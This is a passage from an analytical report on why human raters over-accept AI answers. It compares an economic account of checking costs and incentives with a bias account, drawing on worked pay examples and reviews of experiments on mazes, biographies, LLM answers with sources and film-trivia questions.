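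The benefits differ too. If the answer is right, a check leaves her where she would have been anyway, so she gains only if the answer is wrong and she finds the mistake. Leaving aside the risk that she rejects a right answer by mistake, she should check if

*e* × *d* × *G* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, *G* is what she gains by finding it, and *c* is the verification cost.

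Checking an AI's answer can be worthwhile even when solving the problem alone isn't. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone would be right 70% of the time. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule for solving alone, she should always accept the AI's answer, even if solving took no effort. But if she could spot half of the AI's errors and earned £0.06 for each one she corrected, a check would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £0.06, or 0.3p, on average. She should check whenever the time and effort are worth less than that to her. People may therefore be useful raters of answers they couldn't have written themselves.

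Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. The value of checking has the same form as above, except that the worker also chooses how thoroughly to check. Because she and her employer may value success, failure and effort differently, she can check less than the employer would like even though she is fully rational and knows exactly how good the AI is.

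### An invented piece-rate example

Suppose a rater earns $1 per task and spends two minutes on each if she approves the answer without checking it. A proper check adds eight minutes, enough time to approve four more answers, so it costs her $4. Suppose also that 10% of answers are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and the buyer audits 5% of tasks.

She can be penalized for approving a wrong answer only if the buyer audits that task. The chance that a given check saves her from a penalty is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.004, or one in 250. That chance is worth more than $4 only if the penalty is more than $4 / 0.004 = $1,000.

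| | Cost of the check | Chance that it prevents a penalty | Checking pays if the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4.00 | 1 in 250 | $1,000 |
| Check takes 1 minute | $0.50 | 1 in 250 | $125 |
| Buyer audits 50% of tasks | $4.00 | 1 in 25 | $100 |
| 1% of answers are wrong | $4.00 | 1 in 2,500 | $10,000 |

Each row below the original changes one figure and keeps the others. If a check took one minute and the audit rate were 50%, a penalty of $12.50 would be enough.

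At $30 an hour, a rater who never checked would need more than 33 hours to earn $1,000, so any ordinary fine on a $1 task would be far smaller than that. But if she worked 20 hours a week on the project, losing the job and taking two weeks to find similar work would cost her $1,200. If a single audited error always led to removal, she should check every answer. If each audited error instead raised her chance of removal by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be $120, and she should check none.

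Now suppose the rater can do part of the check instead of all or none of it. She finds 40% of errors by spending two minutes on the riskiest claim, and another 40% in the remaining six minutes. The first two minutes cost $1 and are worth spending if the penalty exceeds $500. The other six cost $3 and are worth spending only if it exceeds $1,500. With a penalty of $800, she would check nothing if she had to choose between a full check and none, and her over-acceptance would be 100%. If she could split the check, she would spend two minutes on each answer, and her over-acceptance would be 60%. Rational inattention predicts this kind of partial checking.

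### What the example assumes

The $4 cost depends on a steady supply of tasks. If the queue is empty, a rater who spends eight minutes checking gives up only free time. If she values that time at $5 an hour, the check costs her $0.67, and a penalty of about $167 is enough to justify it. Raters who often wait for work, as many in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey did, should therefore check more when the queue is empty, unless finishing early helps them catch the next task.

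Uncapped hourly pay makes a bigger difference. At $30 an hour, the rater earns $4 for the eight minutes she spends checking, so she loses no earnings. If she doesn't mind the work, any penalty makes checking worthwhile. If she finds it tedious and would give up $0.20 to avoid it, the penalty has to exceed $50. With a five-minute cap, however, she isn't paid for half of the ten minutes she needs, which costs her $2.50 and raises the necessary penalty to $625.

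Even under uncapped hourly pay, checking costs raters money if working slowly puts them at risk of removal. Suppose each slow task raises a rater's chance of removal by 0.1 percentage points, and removal would cost her $2,000. A check then costs her an expected $2, and is worthwhile only if missing an error would cost her more than $500. A buyer that pays by the hour but removes slow workers could see almost as little checking as one that pays by the piece.

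The example also leaves out conscience, since some raters want to get answers right whether or not anyone audits them. In the original example, where a check finds an error 8% of the time, a rater would have to value each error she found at $50 for conscience alone to justify checking every answer. The calculation also assumes that auditors never make mistakes and that rejecting an answer takes no extra work. If a rater has to explain each rejection in writing, finding an error adds unpaid minutes, which makes checking even less attractive.

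Finally, the rater has to know the probabilities. If she believes that 2% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 10%, she will think checking pays only if the penalty exceeds $5,000. If the penalty is actually $2,000, she won't check, though she should. Her choice is reasonable given her mistaken belief. More pay could still get her to check, but telling her how often answers are wrong would be cheaper. The economic and bias accounts overlap here, since a rater might underestimate the error rate because the answers read so well.

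### Why rarer errors make checking less worthwhile

In the example, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% raises the necessary penalty tenfold. The check takes as long as before, but the rater finds an error about once in 125 checks instead of once in about 12. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, and that a firm may even have reason to choose a less reliable system to keep its staff alert.

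Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. In their model, a worker receives AI answers that are wrong with probability *p* and chooses an effort level between 0 and 1. More effort makes her more likely to correct an error but is more burdensome. If her pay depends linearly on how many of her answers are right, keeping her effort above any fixed level requires an expected payment that grows at least in proportion to 1/*p* as *p* falls. The result also applies to paying for correct answers to gold questions, if AI errors are as rare on those questions as in the ordinary work.

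A simple case shows why. Suppose that effort *e* finds a share *e* of the errors and costs the worker *e*²/2, and that she earns *R* for each right answer. Her expected payoff is

*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

which is highest at *e* = *p* × *R*. To get her to find half the errors, the employer has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*. That is 5 if 10% of answers are wrong and 50 if 1% are. Checking at full effort costs her just 0.5, so at the lower error rate the employer has to offer 100 times that cost for every right answer, nearly all of which the AI got right by itself.

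More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a clean record over many tasks, don't remove the problem as long as pay depends only on measured accuracy. Yin and colleagues show that the necessary payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but the lower bound they prove rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, that bound only doubles as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Both results assume that the employer plants no errors beyond those the AI makes naturally.

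The model in Huang and colleagues can show how much checking declines. In their numerical example, success is worth 8 to the worker, failure costs her 6, and she gets 75% of tasks right on her own. Suppose in addition that redoing a task costs her 2.5, so that finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. One unit of checking effort costs 1 and finds two thirds of errors, while half a unit finds half of them. The effort that is best for her then leads to these results:

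| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Share of errors found | Over-acceptance | Wrong answers approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 58% | 42% | 148 |
| 20% | 44% | 56% | 112 |
| 10% | 21% | 79% | 79 |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

Once fewer than 6.25% of answers are wrong, even the most productive moment of checking is not worthwhile for her, so she stops checking. She still approves fewer wrong answers in total because the AI makes fewer mistakes, but that total falls by only about two thirds, while the AI's mistakes fall by six sevenths. A buyer who looked only at over-acceptance would think the workers had become much worse, although their preferences and abilities are the same in every row.

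An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua offers some support for the prediction. He gave recruiters AI recommendations of different quality to help them assess résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI, which was 75% accurate, were more critical and improved with practice. Dell'Acqua gives an economic explanation, that people have little reason to work hard when the AI is very good.

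The bias account also predicts that people will check less as the AI gets better, as participants in the 1993 study by May and colleagues did, because reliable automation would make them complacent. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to compare the decline in checking with the decline that the payoffs justify. A recruiter who halves her checking when the error rate halves may be responding sensibly, but she is not if she stops checking altogether while errors remain common and have serious consequences for her.

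### Results that would refute the theory

One objection is that any skipped check can be explained as not worth the effort. This is hard to answer by measurement alone because effort and human accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks, as Holstein and colleagues admit. The claim that raters satisfice, or accept any answer that seems good enough, is even harder to refute because almost any approval is consistent with a low enough standard.

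Optimisation and rational inattention do rule some things out, even if nobody can measure effort. Chen and colleagues cite research that infers how people spend their attention from the choices they make, and its simplest test takes only a few lines. Suppose the reward for each right verdict rises from *R*₁ to *R*₂ and nothing else changes. At the lower reward, a rater's accuracy is *a*₁ and her effort costs her *k*₁. At the higher reward, they are *a*₂ and *k*₂. If she chose the best option both times, then

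*R*₁ × *a*₁ − *k*₁ ≥ *R*₁ × *a*₂ − *k*₂

*R*₂ × *a*₂ − *k*₂ ≥ *R*₂ × *a*₁ − *k*₁

Adding the two lines cancels the effort terms and leaves (*R*₂ − *R*₁) × (*a*₂ − *a*₁) ≥ 0. Since *R*₂ is larger than *R*₁, *a*₂ can't be smaller than *a*₁. An experiment in which higher pay for accuracy reliably made people less accurate would therefore contradict both versions, however burdensome people found the effort and whether or not they weighed it consciously. Defenders would have to show that the higher pay had also made the task harder, for example by making people nervous.

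The test applies to whatever outcome the buyer rewards. If the buyer pays a bonus for overall accuracy, over-acceptance could rise even as accuracy improves, because the rater might approve more correct and more incorrect answers. If the buyer pays a bonus only for rejecting wrong answers, over-acceptance can't rise.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not significantly reduce overreliance. This result counts against the theory if the bonus was worth more than the extra time spent checking, but is weak evidence either way if it was not. To decide which applies, researchers need the quantities used in the worked example: how long a check takes, what the rater's time is worth, the error rate, and the rater's chances of finding an error and of facing a penalty.

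With those figures, researchers could test the theory and find it clearly wrong. Suppose a check takes five seconds, which costs about four cents at $30 an hour. Suppose also that 10% of answers are wrong, the check finds 95% of errors, the buyer audits half of all tasks, and the rater knows all this. Checking pays if the penalty for a missed error found in an audit is more than about 88 cents. If the penalty were $20 and raters still skipped most checks, an economist could defend the theory only by claiming that five seconds of attention cost them nearly a dollar. Researchers could refute that claim, and with it the theory, by showing that the same people accept a few cents for five seconds of similar work with no AI involved.

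Another test is to give raters accurate information about the error rate. A rater who learns that errors are five times as common as she thought should check more if the benefit now outweighs the time and effort, and so should one who can see that a particular answer is especially likely to be wrong. If raters understood the information and had time to act on it but checked no more than before, the problem would be something other than the time and effort that checking takes.

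Before running their experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted when explanations would reduce overreliance on AI. If an explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, people should ignore it and overrely on the AI as much as they would without it. If the task gets harder but the explanation stays as easy to check, the explanation should reduce overreliance more. Making the explanation easier to check should also reduce overreliance. If people were biased in favour of anything that comes with an explanation, there would be no reason to expect this pattern, because they would be more trusting however easy the explanation was to check.

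## Does over-acceptance fall when checking becomes cheaper?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their predictions with mazes, which have an indisputable correct exit and which most people can solve with enough patience. Experimenters can also vary how long an explanation takes to follow. Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance mostly fell when errors became easier to find. This supports the economic account only if people could have found the errors before but hadn't bothered to check. Some of the results could equally come from people who checked and missed the errors.

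### How the maze studies worked

Each participant saw a maze with four exits and had to say which exit the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some groups also saw its route to that exit. The route was correct when the suggestion was right but went through a wall when it was wrong, so a participant who followed it closely could spot the mistake without solving the maze. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

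The AI was right 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilots were right 83.5% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted the two figures to be close so that nobody would defer to the AI just because it was much better. But 83.5% is an average over all three maze sizes. If people solved fewer than 80% of the hard mazes, the AI was more accurate on those, and accepting its suggestions could raise a participant's score as well as save her effort.

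The participants came from the crowdwork site Prolific and received $4 for about 20 minutes. They practised with feedback, then did the real mazes without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. In the first three studies a correct exit earned nothing extra, so checking brought no financial gain. People who checked anyway may have done so out of interest (some said they enjoyed the mazes), out of conscience, or to protect their approval rating on the site. They needed a rating of at least 95% to take part.

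### Harder mazes and clearer routes

Study 1 compared people who saw only the suggestion with people who also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In each group, 85 people did easy and medium mazes and another 85 did hard ones. In Study 2, 170 new participants got the route in words ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace across the maze step by step. Study 3 used only hard mazes and tried two ways of making mistakes obvious: the highlighted route either stopped where it would have crossed a wall (16 people) or turned blue there (15 people). Study 4 also used hard mazes and varied the bonus for a correct exit between 1 cent and 50 cents.

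Vasconcelos and colleagues show most overreliance rates only in charts. Their tables give model coefficients, which can't be percentage points because one interval runs past 150. The coefficients are probably differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that assumption, the last column below shows what each difference would mean if the first group had accepted 60% of wrong suggestions. The 60% is invented, only to give a sense of size.

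| Study | More overreliance, compared with less | Difference | 95% interval | Would turn 60% into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium mazes, compared with easy (no route shown) | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 3% |
| 1 | No route, compared with highlighted (easy) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 56% |
| 1 | No route, compared with highlighted (medium) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 38% |
| 1 | No route, compared with highlighted (hard) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 21% |
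| 2 | Written route, compared with highlighted (medium) | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 23% |
| 2 | Written route, compared with highlighted (hard) | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 23% |
| 3 | Highlighted route, compared with one that stops at the wall (hard) | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 | 25% |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent, compared with 50 cents (hard) | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 37% |
| 4 | No route, compared with highlighted (hard) | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 11% |

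Without a highlighted route, people accepted many more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route clearly reduced overreliance only on the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too, but this prediction failed because the interval for the estimated reduction included zero. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, captioned its chart as if explanations had also worked on medium mazes (XAI is short for explainable AI). The paper's model didn't support the caption, and the 2023 article corrects it.

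The researchers had also predicted that highlighting would make no difference on easy mazes, and they count this as confirmed. But the interval for easy mazes is too wide to confirm it, because it includes a reduction larger than the one they estimated for hard mazes. And if people already rejected nearly every wrong suggestion on easy mazes, no explanation could have helped much. Showing that explanations help more as tasks get harder would require directly comparing the effects on easy and hard mazes, and their tables don't include that comparison.

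Study 2 gives clearer results. Written routes led to more overreliance than highlighted ones on both medium and hard mazes, although the two contained the same information. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no difference between written routes and no route in an unplanned comparison. This counts against one version of the bias account, on which people generally take any explanation as a sign of competence, because the written routes should then have made people more trusting.

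In Study 3, 15 people saw routes that turned blue, and none of them accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were each shown, so the 0% rests on 45 decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked whether some overreliance would always remain, and in this group none did. With so few people, up to about 18% of all such participants could still be people who would accept at least one wrong suggestion. The study was exploratory, and its comparison groups came from Studies 1 and 2, so people were not randomly assigned to the blue routes or the comparison groups. Even so, a fall to zero is hard to explain by chance or by differences between recruits. Routes that merely stopped at the wall did not reduce overreliance clearly more than ordinary highlighting did.

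### What checking was worth to the participants

Study 4 is the only one of the four that did not vary the checking task itself. Each of its 114 participants did half the mazes for 1 cent per correct exit and half for 50 cents, in random order, and 57 saw highlighted routes throughout. Overreliance was lower when the bonus was higher.

A participant who expected one suggestion in five to be wrong, as in the practice round, and who caught every error would gain 10 cents per maze by checking at the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents at the 1-cent bonus. The study paid about 20 cents a minute, so checking was worth roughly 30 seconds at most for the higher bonus and about half a second for the lower one. Money alone therefore gave nobody a reason to check at 1 cent, and gave people a reason at 50 cents only if they could find the error fairly quickly.

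In Study 5, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a method from research on mental effort to measure how much money people would give up for an easier task. After some practice, each of 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the suggestion and its route for 50. The pay for the version with the route was supposed to fall each time a participant chose it and rise each time she refused it. After five choices, the researchers calculated the route's value to her as 100 credits minus the latest offer for that version.

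Participants valued highlighted routes 18.6 credits more than written ones on medium mazes (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8). They also valued highlighted routes 17.0 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (5.2 to 28.7). On a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the average participant would give up about 1.9 cents more for highlighting than for written directions. Participants earned that much in just under six seconds at the study's pay rate.

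Under the method, the offer should fall towards zero for someone who takes the route every time, but under the article's formula it falls from 50 credits to 25, rises to 37.5 and settles at around 33. With that formula, the procedure could never record a value above about 67 credits, even for a person who would have paid all 100. The formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, the problem affects the absolute values more than the comparisons between kinds of route.

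Study 5 provides the separate measure of effort that the economic account needs. Its results match behaviour in one comparison, since people valued highlighted routes more than written ones and also overrelied less with them. The results match less well in the other comparison. People valued a highlighted route more on medium mazes than on easy ones, but in Study 1 it didn't clearly reduce overreliance on either. Participants may also like a route because it makes them more comfortable accepting the suggestion, whether or not they follow it to the end.

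Without such a measure, differences in effort can be used to explain too many results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier experiments because the tasks were too easy or the explanations took too much work to follow. They argue that judging whether a review is positive takes little effort anyway, while the explanations for law school admission test questions were as hard to follow as the questions. They apply the same reasoning to the meal photographs in the forcing experiment. But noticing that the AI's list of ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrates seems like less work than tracing a route through a 50 by 50 maze. The bidding procedure from Study 5 could show whether participants agree.

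### Unable or unwilling to check

A person who accepts a wrong answer may not have looked for the error, or may have looked and failed to find it. Let *q* be the share of wrong answers she checks and *d* the share of errors that a check finds. If she accepts whatever she hasn't found to be wrong, then

over-acceptance = 1 − *q* × *d*

The same figure can describe people with quite different problems:

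| | Wrong answers she checks (*q*) | Errors a check finds (*d*) | Over-acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able but unwilling | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Willing but unable | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| A mixture | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Paying more for accuracy could eliminate the first person's over-acceptance, but it would not help the second, who needs more knowledge, a better source or an easier task. The two problems also make each other worse. A check is worth making only if *e* × *d* × *G* > *c*, so someone who knows she is unlikely to find an error has less reason to look for one. To an observer she seems lazy, but she would check if she were better at finding errors.

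Tracing a path through 2,500 squares takes longer than through 100, so a bigger maze makes people less willing to check the AI's answer. It also makes them more likely to get lost if they try. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested each candidate maze on six crowdworkers, keeping an easy maze only if all six solved it and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed. So some of the additional overreliance on harder mazes must come from people who tried and got lost. Some of it may not involve the AI at all, since a participant who ignores the suggestion and guesses among four exits will pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time.

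The written routes have a similar problem. They take longer to follow, but people can also easily miscount the steps in a long string of lefts and rights and miss the wall. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to know how often people found the wall when they had to trace the whole route and had a strong reason to get it right. A record of how long participants looked at each wrong suggestion would also help, because anyone who accepted one after three seconds can't have followed the route.

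The blue marker result is also consistent with the bias account, because a line that suddenly changes colour makes people stop and think. The result rules out the strongest form of that account, in which people follow the AI even when its mistake is in plain view. It doesn't show that people were weighing costs before the line turned blue.

Besides making the check easier, the blue marker comes close to revealing that the suggestion is wrong. The experimenters could add it because a computer can detect when a line crosses a wall. If software could mark the false sentences in a chatbot's answer the same way, raters would have little left to find. Vasconcelos sees the lack of good explanations as the main practical obstacle. She says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques that take much less work to check than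 the task itself, and "maybe we need to build some".

Study 4 avoids most of these difficulties. A participant's eyesight and patience for mazes were presumably the same in both halves, and so was the kind of explanation she saw. If she accepted fewer wrong suggestions for a 50-cent bonus than for a 1-cent bonus, she must have been able to find some of the errors she missed at the lower bonus. At least part of the overreliance on hard mazes therefore came from unwillingness to check more carefully. This is the best support for the economic account in the series, though the study varied the reward rather than how much effort checking took.

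Pilot studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues give the bias account some support. The researchers noticed that small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results. A progress bar might change how much time people think they have left. But a name doesn't affect how long a check takes or how likely a suggestion is to be wrong, so if it changed how often people accepted suggestions, that would fit the bias account. For the main studies, the researchers chose the most neutral version of each feature, which made the effect of checking effort easier to see but left the size of these other effects unknown.

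### Explanations that help only people who know the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the reverse of the maze results. Their explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard.

The 200 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple text classifier suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against the suggestion. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, but they differed in how clearly they pointed to one profession. Zhang and colleagues call this decision difficulty, to distinguish it from the complexity of a maze.

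They measured this difficulty by how far people agreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the score is

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers spread evenly over the five professions. The experiment used 14 biographies that the classifier had got wrong. Their scores ranged from 0.10 (92% of people agreed) to 0.66 (47% agreed). A biography that nearly everyone misreads in the same way would count as easy.

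Each participant first classified nine biographies alone and then 19 with the AI, which was wrong on five of them. People agreed with wrong suggestions far more often on difficult biographies. On the easiest ones, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong suggestions less often than those who didn't. This gap narrowed as difficulty rose. Judging by the statistical model's coefficients, it closed at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where 60% of people working alone would agree on an answer. Beyond that point, people with highlights followed wrong suggestions slightly more often.

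The statistical support for this pattern is weak. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI changed significantly with difficulty (*p* = 0.039), but their effect on choosing the right profession did not (*p* = 0.118). Because participants had also classified biographies without help, Zhang and colleagues could measure how much a wrong suggestion raised the share of people giving that wrong answer. This increase didn't differ significantly between the two groups at any level of difficulty. The maze studies have no such baseline, so they can't distinguish people misled by the AI from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

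Zhang and colleagues were also surprised that, in the baseline, a wrong suggestion made people do worse than they did by themselves, even on the easiest biographies. Participants averaged about half a minute per decision, including time for instructions and forms, so most of them were probably reading the text. The result looks like bias, since the right answer was in the text, but the pay could also explain it. Each correct answer earned a penny on top of a £2 fee. With about a quarter of suggestions wrong, checking perfectly instead of always accepting the suggestion would have added roughly a quarter of a penny per decision, which participants earned on average in about one second. Even skimming the text and relying on the AI for the rest took more effort than the bonus justified.

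### Reconciling the mazes with the biographies

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest, because their explanations worked differently. A highlighted route lets the participant check whether the suggested exit is right. If the route crosses a wall, the exit is wrong, and she can see this without knowing the true path. This saves almost no work on a small maze, but on a large one it saves most of the work and makes her more likely to find the error.

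The highlighted words in a biography show only why the classifier chose a profession. If it suggests "physician" and highlights "patients" and "clinic", the reader still has to decide whether the person might be a psychologist. She may notice how little evidence the suggestion was based on if she can already tell from the rest of the text, but otherwise the highlighted words look like reasons to agree.

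In the rule for when to check, a highlighted route lowers *c* and raises *d*, most of all on hard mazes. Highlighted words barely change *c*, because the rater has to read the biography anyway, and their effect on *d* depends on what she knows. When *d* is close to zero, even a very quick check isn't worth making. Both results then follow from the same model, as long as "difficult" isn't used for both tasks that take a long time and questions the person can't answer.

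The economic account gives no obvious reason to expect the improvement on easy biographies, where the highlights saved no effort, and Zhang and colleagues had not expected it either. More likely, the highlights drew people's eyes to the words that mattered, which is closer to the bias account's claims about attention.

Rating work includes some checks that any careful reader can do, such as whether a cited page contains a quotation, and others that require expertise, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable. Highlighting phrases in the answer will be little help to a rater who has no legal training and has to judge the clause. When Google encouraged raters to judge the parts of a specialised answer that they understood, it gave them more work that requires expertise. A doctor or lawyer could do some of these checks in a minute, so one way to make checking quicker is to send the answer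 to a specialist.

### Full and partial explanations

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points in which each connection had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts, a task much like the correction tasks raters do. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations are meant to make people engage with the problem, as the forcing functions of Buçinca and colleagues did.

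Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. If over-acceptance came mainly from a failure to stop and think, partial explanations should have done better, because they demanded more thought. The economic account predicts the observed result, because a full explanation takes less work to check. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effort of checking, since a full explanation also contains more information and lets people find errors that a partial one might leave hidden. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the explanations, perhaps because they were more willing to read them or better at using them.

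The grammar experiment shows that an explanation can help with text, at least where the reader can recognise a mistake once someone points to it. Most people who are told that a verb should be plural can see at once whether that is right, but they can't judge whether a treaty dates from 1713 just by being told that it does.

### Cheaper checks on text

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two experiments on questions about Wikipedia passages. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. Neither experiment seemed to show a large effect, so they stopped both long before reaching the planned number of participants and didn't report the figures.

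The researchers suspect that the hard version of the task wasn't hard. Among people given five paragraphs without highlighting, at least 7 of 17 in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched for the answer. If the task was easy, highlighting saved them little effort, and the economic account wouldn't predict much of a difference. The researchers also say that their original hypothesis was partly mistaken because it assumed that explanations add to the effort of an easy task. These experiments ended early, so they can't refute the economic account. Still, the team got its positive results after moving to mazes, a task it had chosen because explanations could greatly reduce the effort. The maze results show that making checking easier can matter, but they provide little evidence of how much it matters for ordinary prose.

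*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to a rater's work. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and whether collecting rainwater was illegal in Colorado. Participants looked for sources to confirm what ChatGPT told them, and took contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

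The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer presented as coming from an invented model called Theta. They had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to control what each one contained. The answers varied in whether they were right, whether they included an explanation (a few supporting details), and whether they included clickable sources. Every participant saw all the combinations.

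Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, so at least some participants must have learned something from them, either by opening the pages or from what they could see of the links. On the bias account, people might take a row of links as a mark of quality and trust any answer that has one, but then they would have relied more on wrong answers too. An earlier experiment on AI search, which Kim and colleagues cite, gives less reason to think people learn from sources, because its participants rarely clicked on the links.

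Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The economic account can explain why explanations didn't help, since a paragraph of supporting details doesn't make a claim quicker to check and adds several more claims that need checking. But on that account overreliance should have stayed the same, as it did with the written routes in the mazes, and instead it rose. Either people gave answers credit merely for having reasons attached, which would be a bias, or they had learned from experience that answers with detailed reasons are more often right. People also felt more confident in their own answers when an explanation or sources were present.

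Explanations that contradicted themselves had the opposite effect. People relied less on wrong answers with such an explanation than on wrong answers with a consistent one or none. A contradiction is about the easiest error to find, because the reader can spot it without an outside source or knowledge of the subject. The evidence is limited, however, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally when the AI tools wrote the text, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways that also made people doubtful.

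Other researchers have marked the doubtful parts of an answer or had the model express uncertainty in words. According to Kim and colleagues, some of these signals helped people rely on the right answers and others did not. Checking takes as long as before, but the signal shows the reader where an error is most likely, so *e* is higher for the marked claim and she can use her few minutes there. The benefit depends on whether the marks are accurate, since a confident mistake would be unmarked and would get even less attention than before.

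How much sources would help raters depends on how much checking time they save and how the contract pays for the checking that remains. In the invented piece-rate example, even a one-minute check was worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded $125, which is a lot for a $1 task. The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had few questions and no project manager watching their average time. A rater with a five-minute limit and an answer that cites nine web pages might open only one or two of them.

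The sources also have to be real and support the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines which found that answers often contained inaccurate citations and statements that their sources didn't support. They also cite a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented references. An invented reference is easy to expose because the link leads nowhere. A real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim takes longer to check, since the rater has to read all of it to be sure the claim is missing.

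## Does over-acceptance fall when accuracy pays more or time is less short?

In some experiments, including the maze study with bonuses of 1 cent and 50 cents, people paid for accuracy followed wrong AI advice less often. In others, the payment made no measurable difference. Even where it helped, people still accepted many wrong answers. We can't learn anything about bias from these results without knowing how much the payment was worth, whether people could have found the errors, and how often they thought the AI was wrong.

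### Ten cents for a right answer and a ten-cent fine for a wrong one

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could get advice from an AI model (Step 3.5 Flash), and everyone could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the model got nearly all the questions wrong.

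Three of their five experiments, with 2,508 people in total, tested the effect of money. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could win or lose up to 60 cents, which was more than the flat fee of £0.30 (about 40 cents). Participants had to request the advice in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without money at stake, then with it. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and declined answers.

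| Study | AI advice | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 28% → 33% | 17% → 21% | 55% → 46% |
| 2 | On request | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 89% → 81% |
| 3 | None | 28% → 27% | 32% → 41% | 40% → 32% |
| 3 | On request | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 87% → 76% |
| 4 | None | 27% → 27% | 35% → 39% | 38% → 34% |
| 4 | Automatic | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 92% → 79% |

Among people with AI advice, the share of wrong answers fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when money was at stake. This share is only a rough measure of over-acceptance, because some wrong answers were people's own guesses. With money at stake, people also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3.

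The payment rewarded right answers minus wrong ones, and that difference improved in all six rows. These results therefore pass the test from the section on the economic account, that people should not do worse at whatever a payment rewards.

But most of the problem remained when money was at stake. Under the same payment rule, people with AI gave wrong answers to 76% to 81% of the questions, compared with 32% to 46% for people without it. Anyone who declined every question would have broken even. Judging by the averages, people with AI lost 36 to 39 cents each under the rule, nearly their whole fee, while people without it lost 3 to 8 cents.

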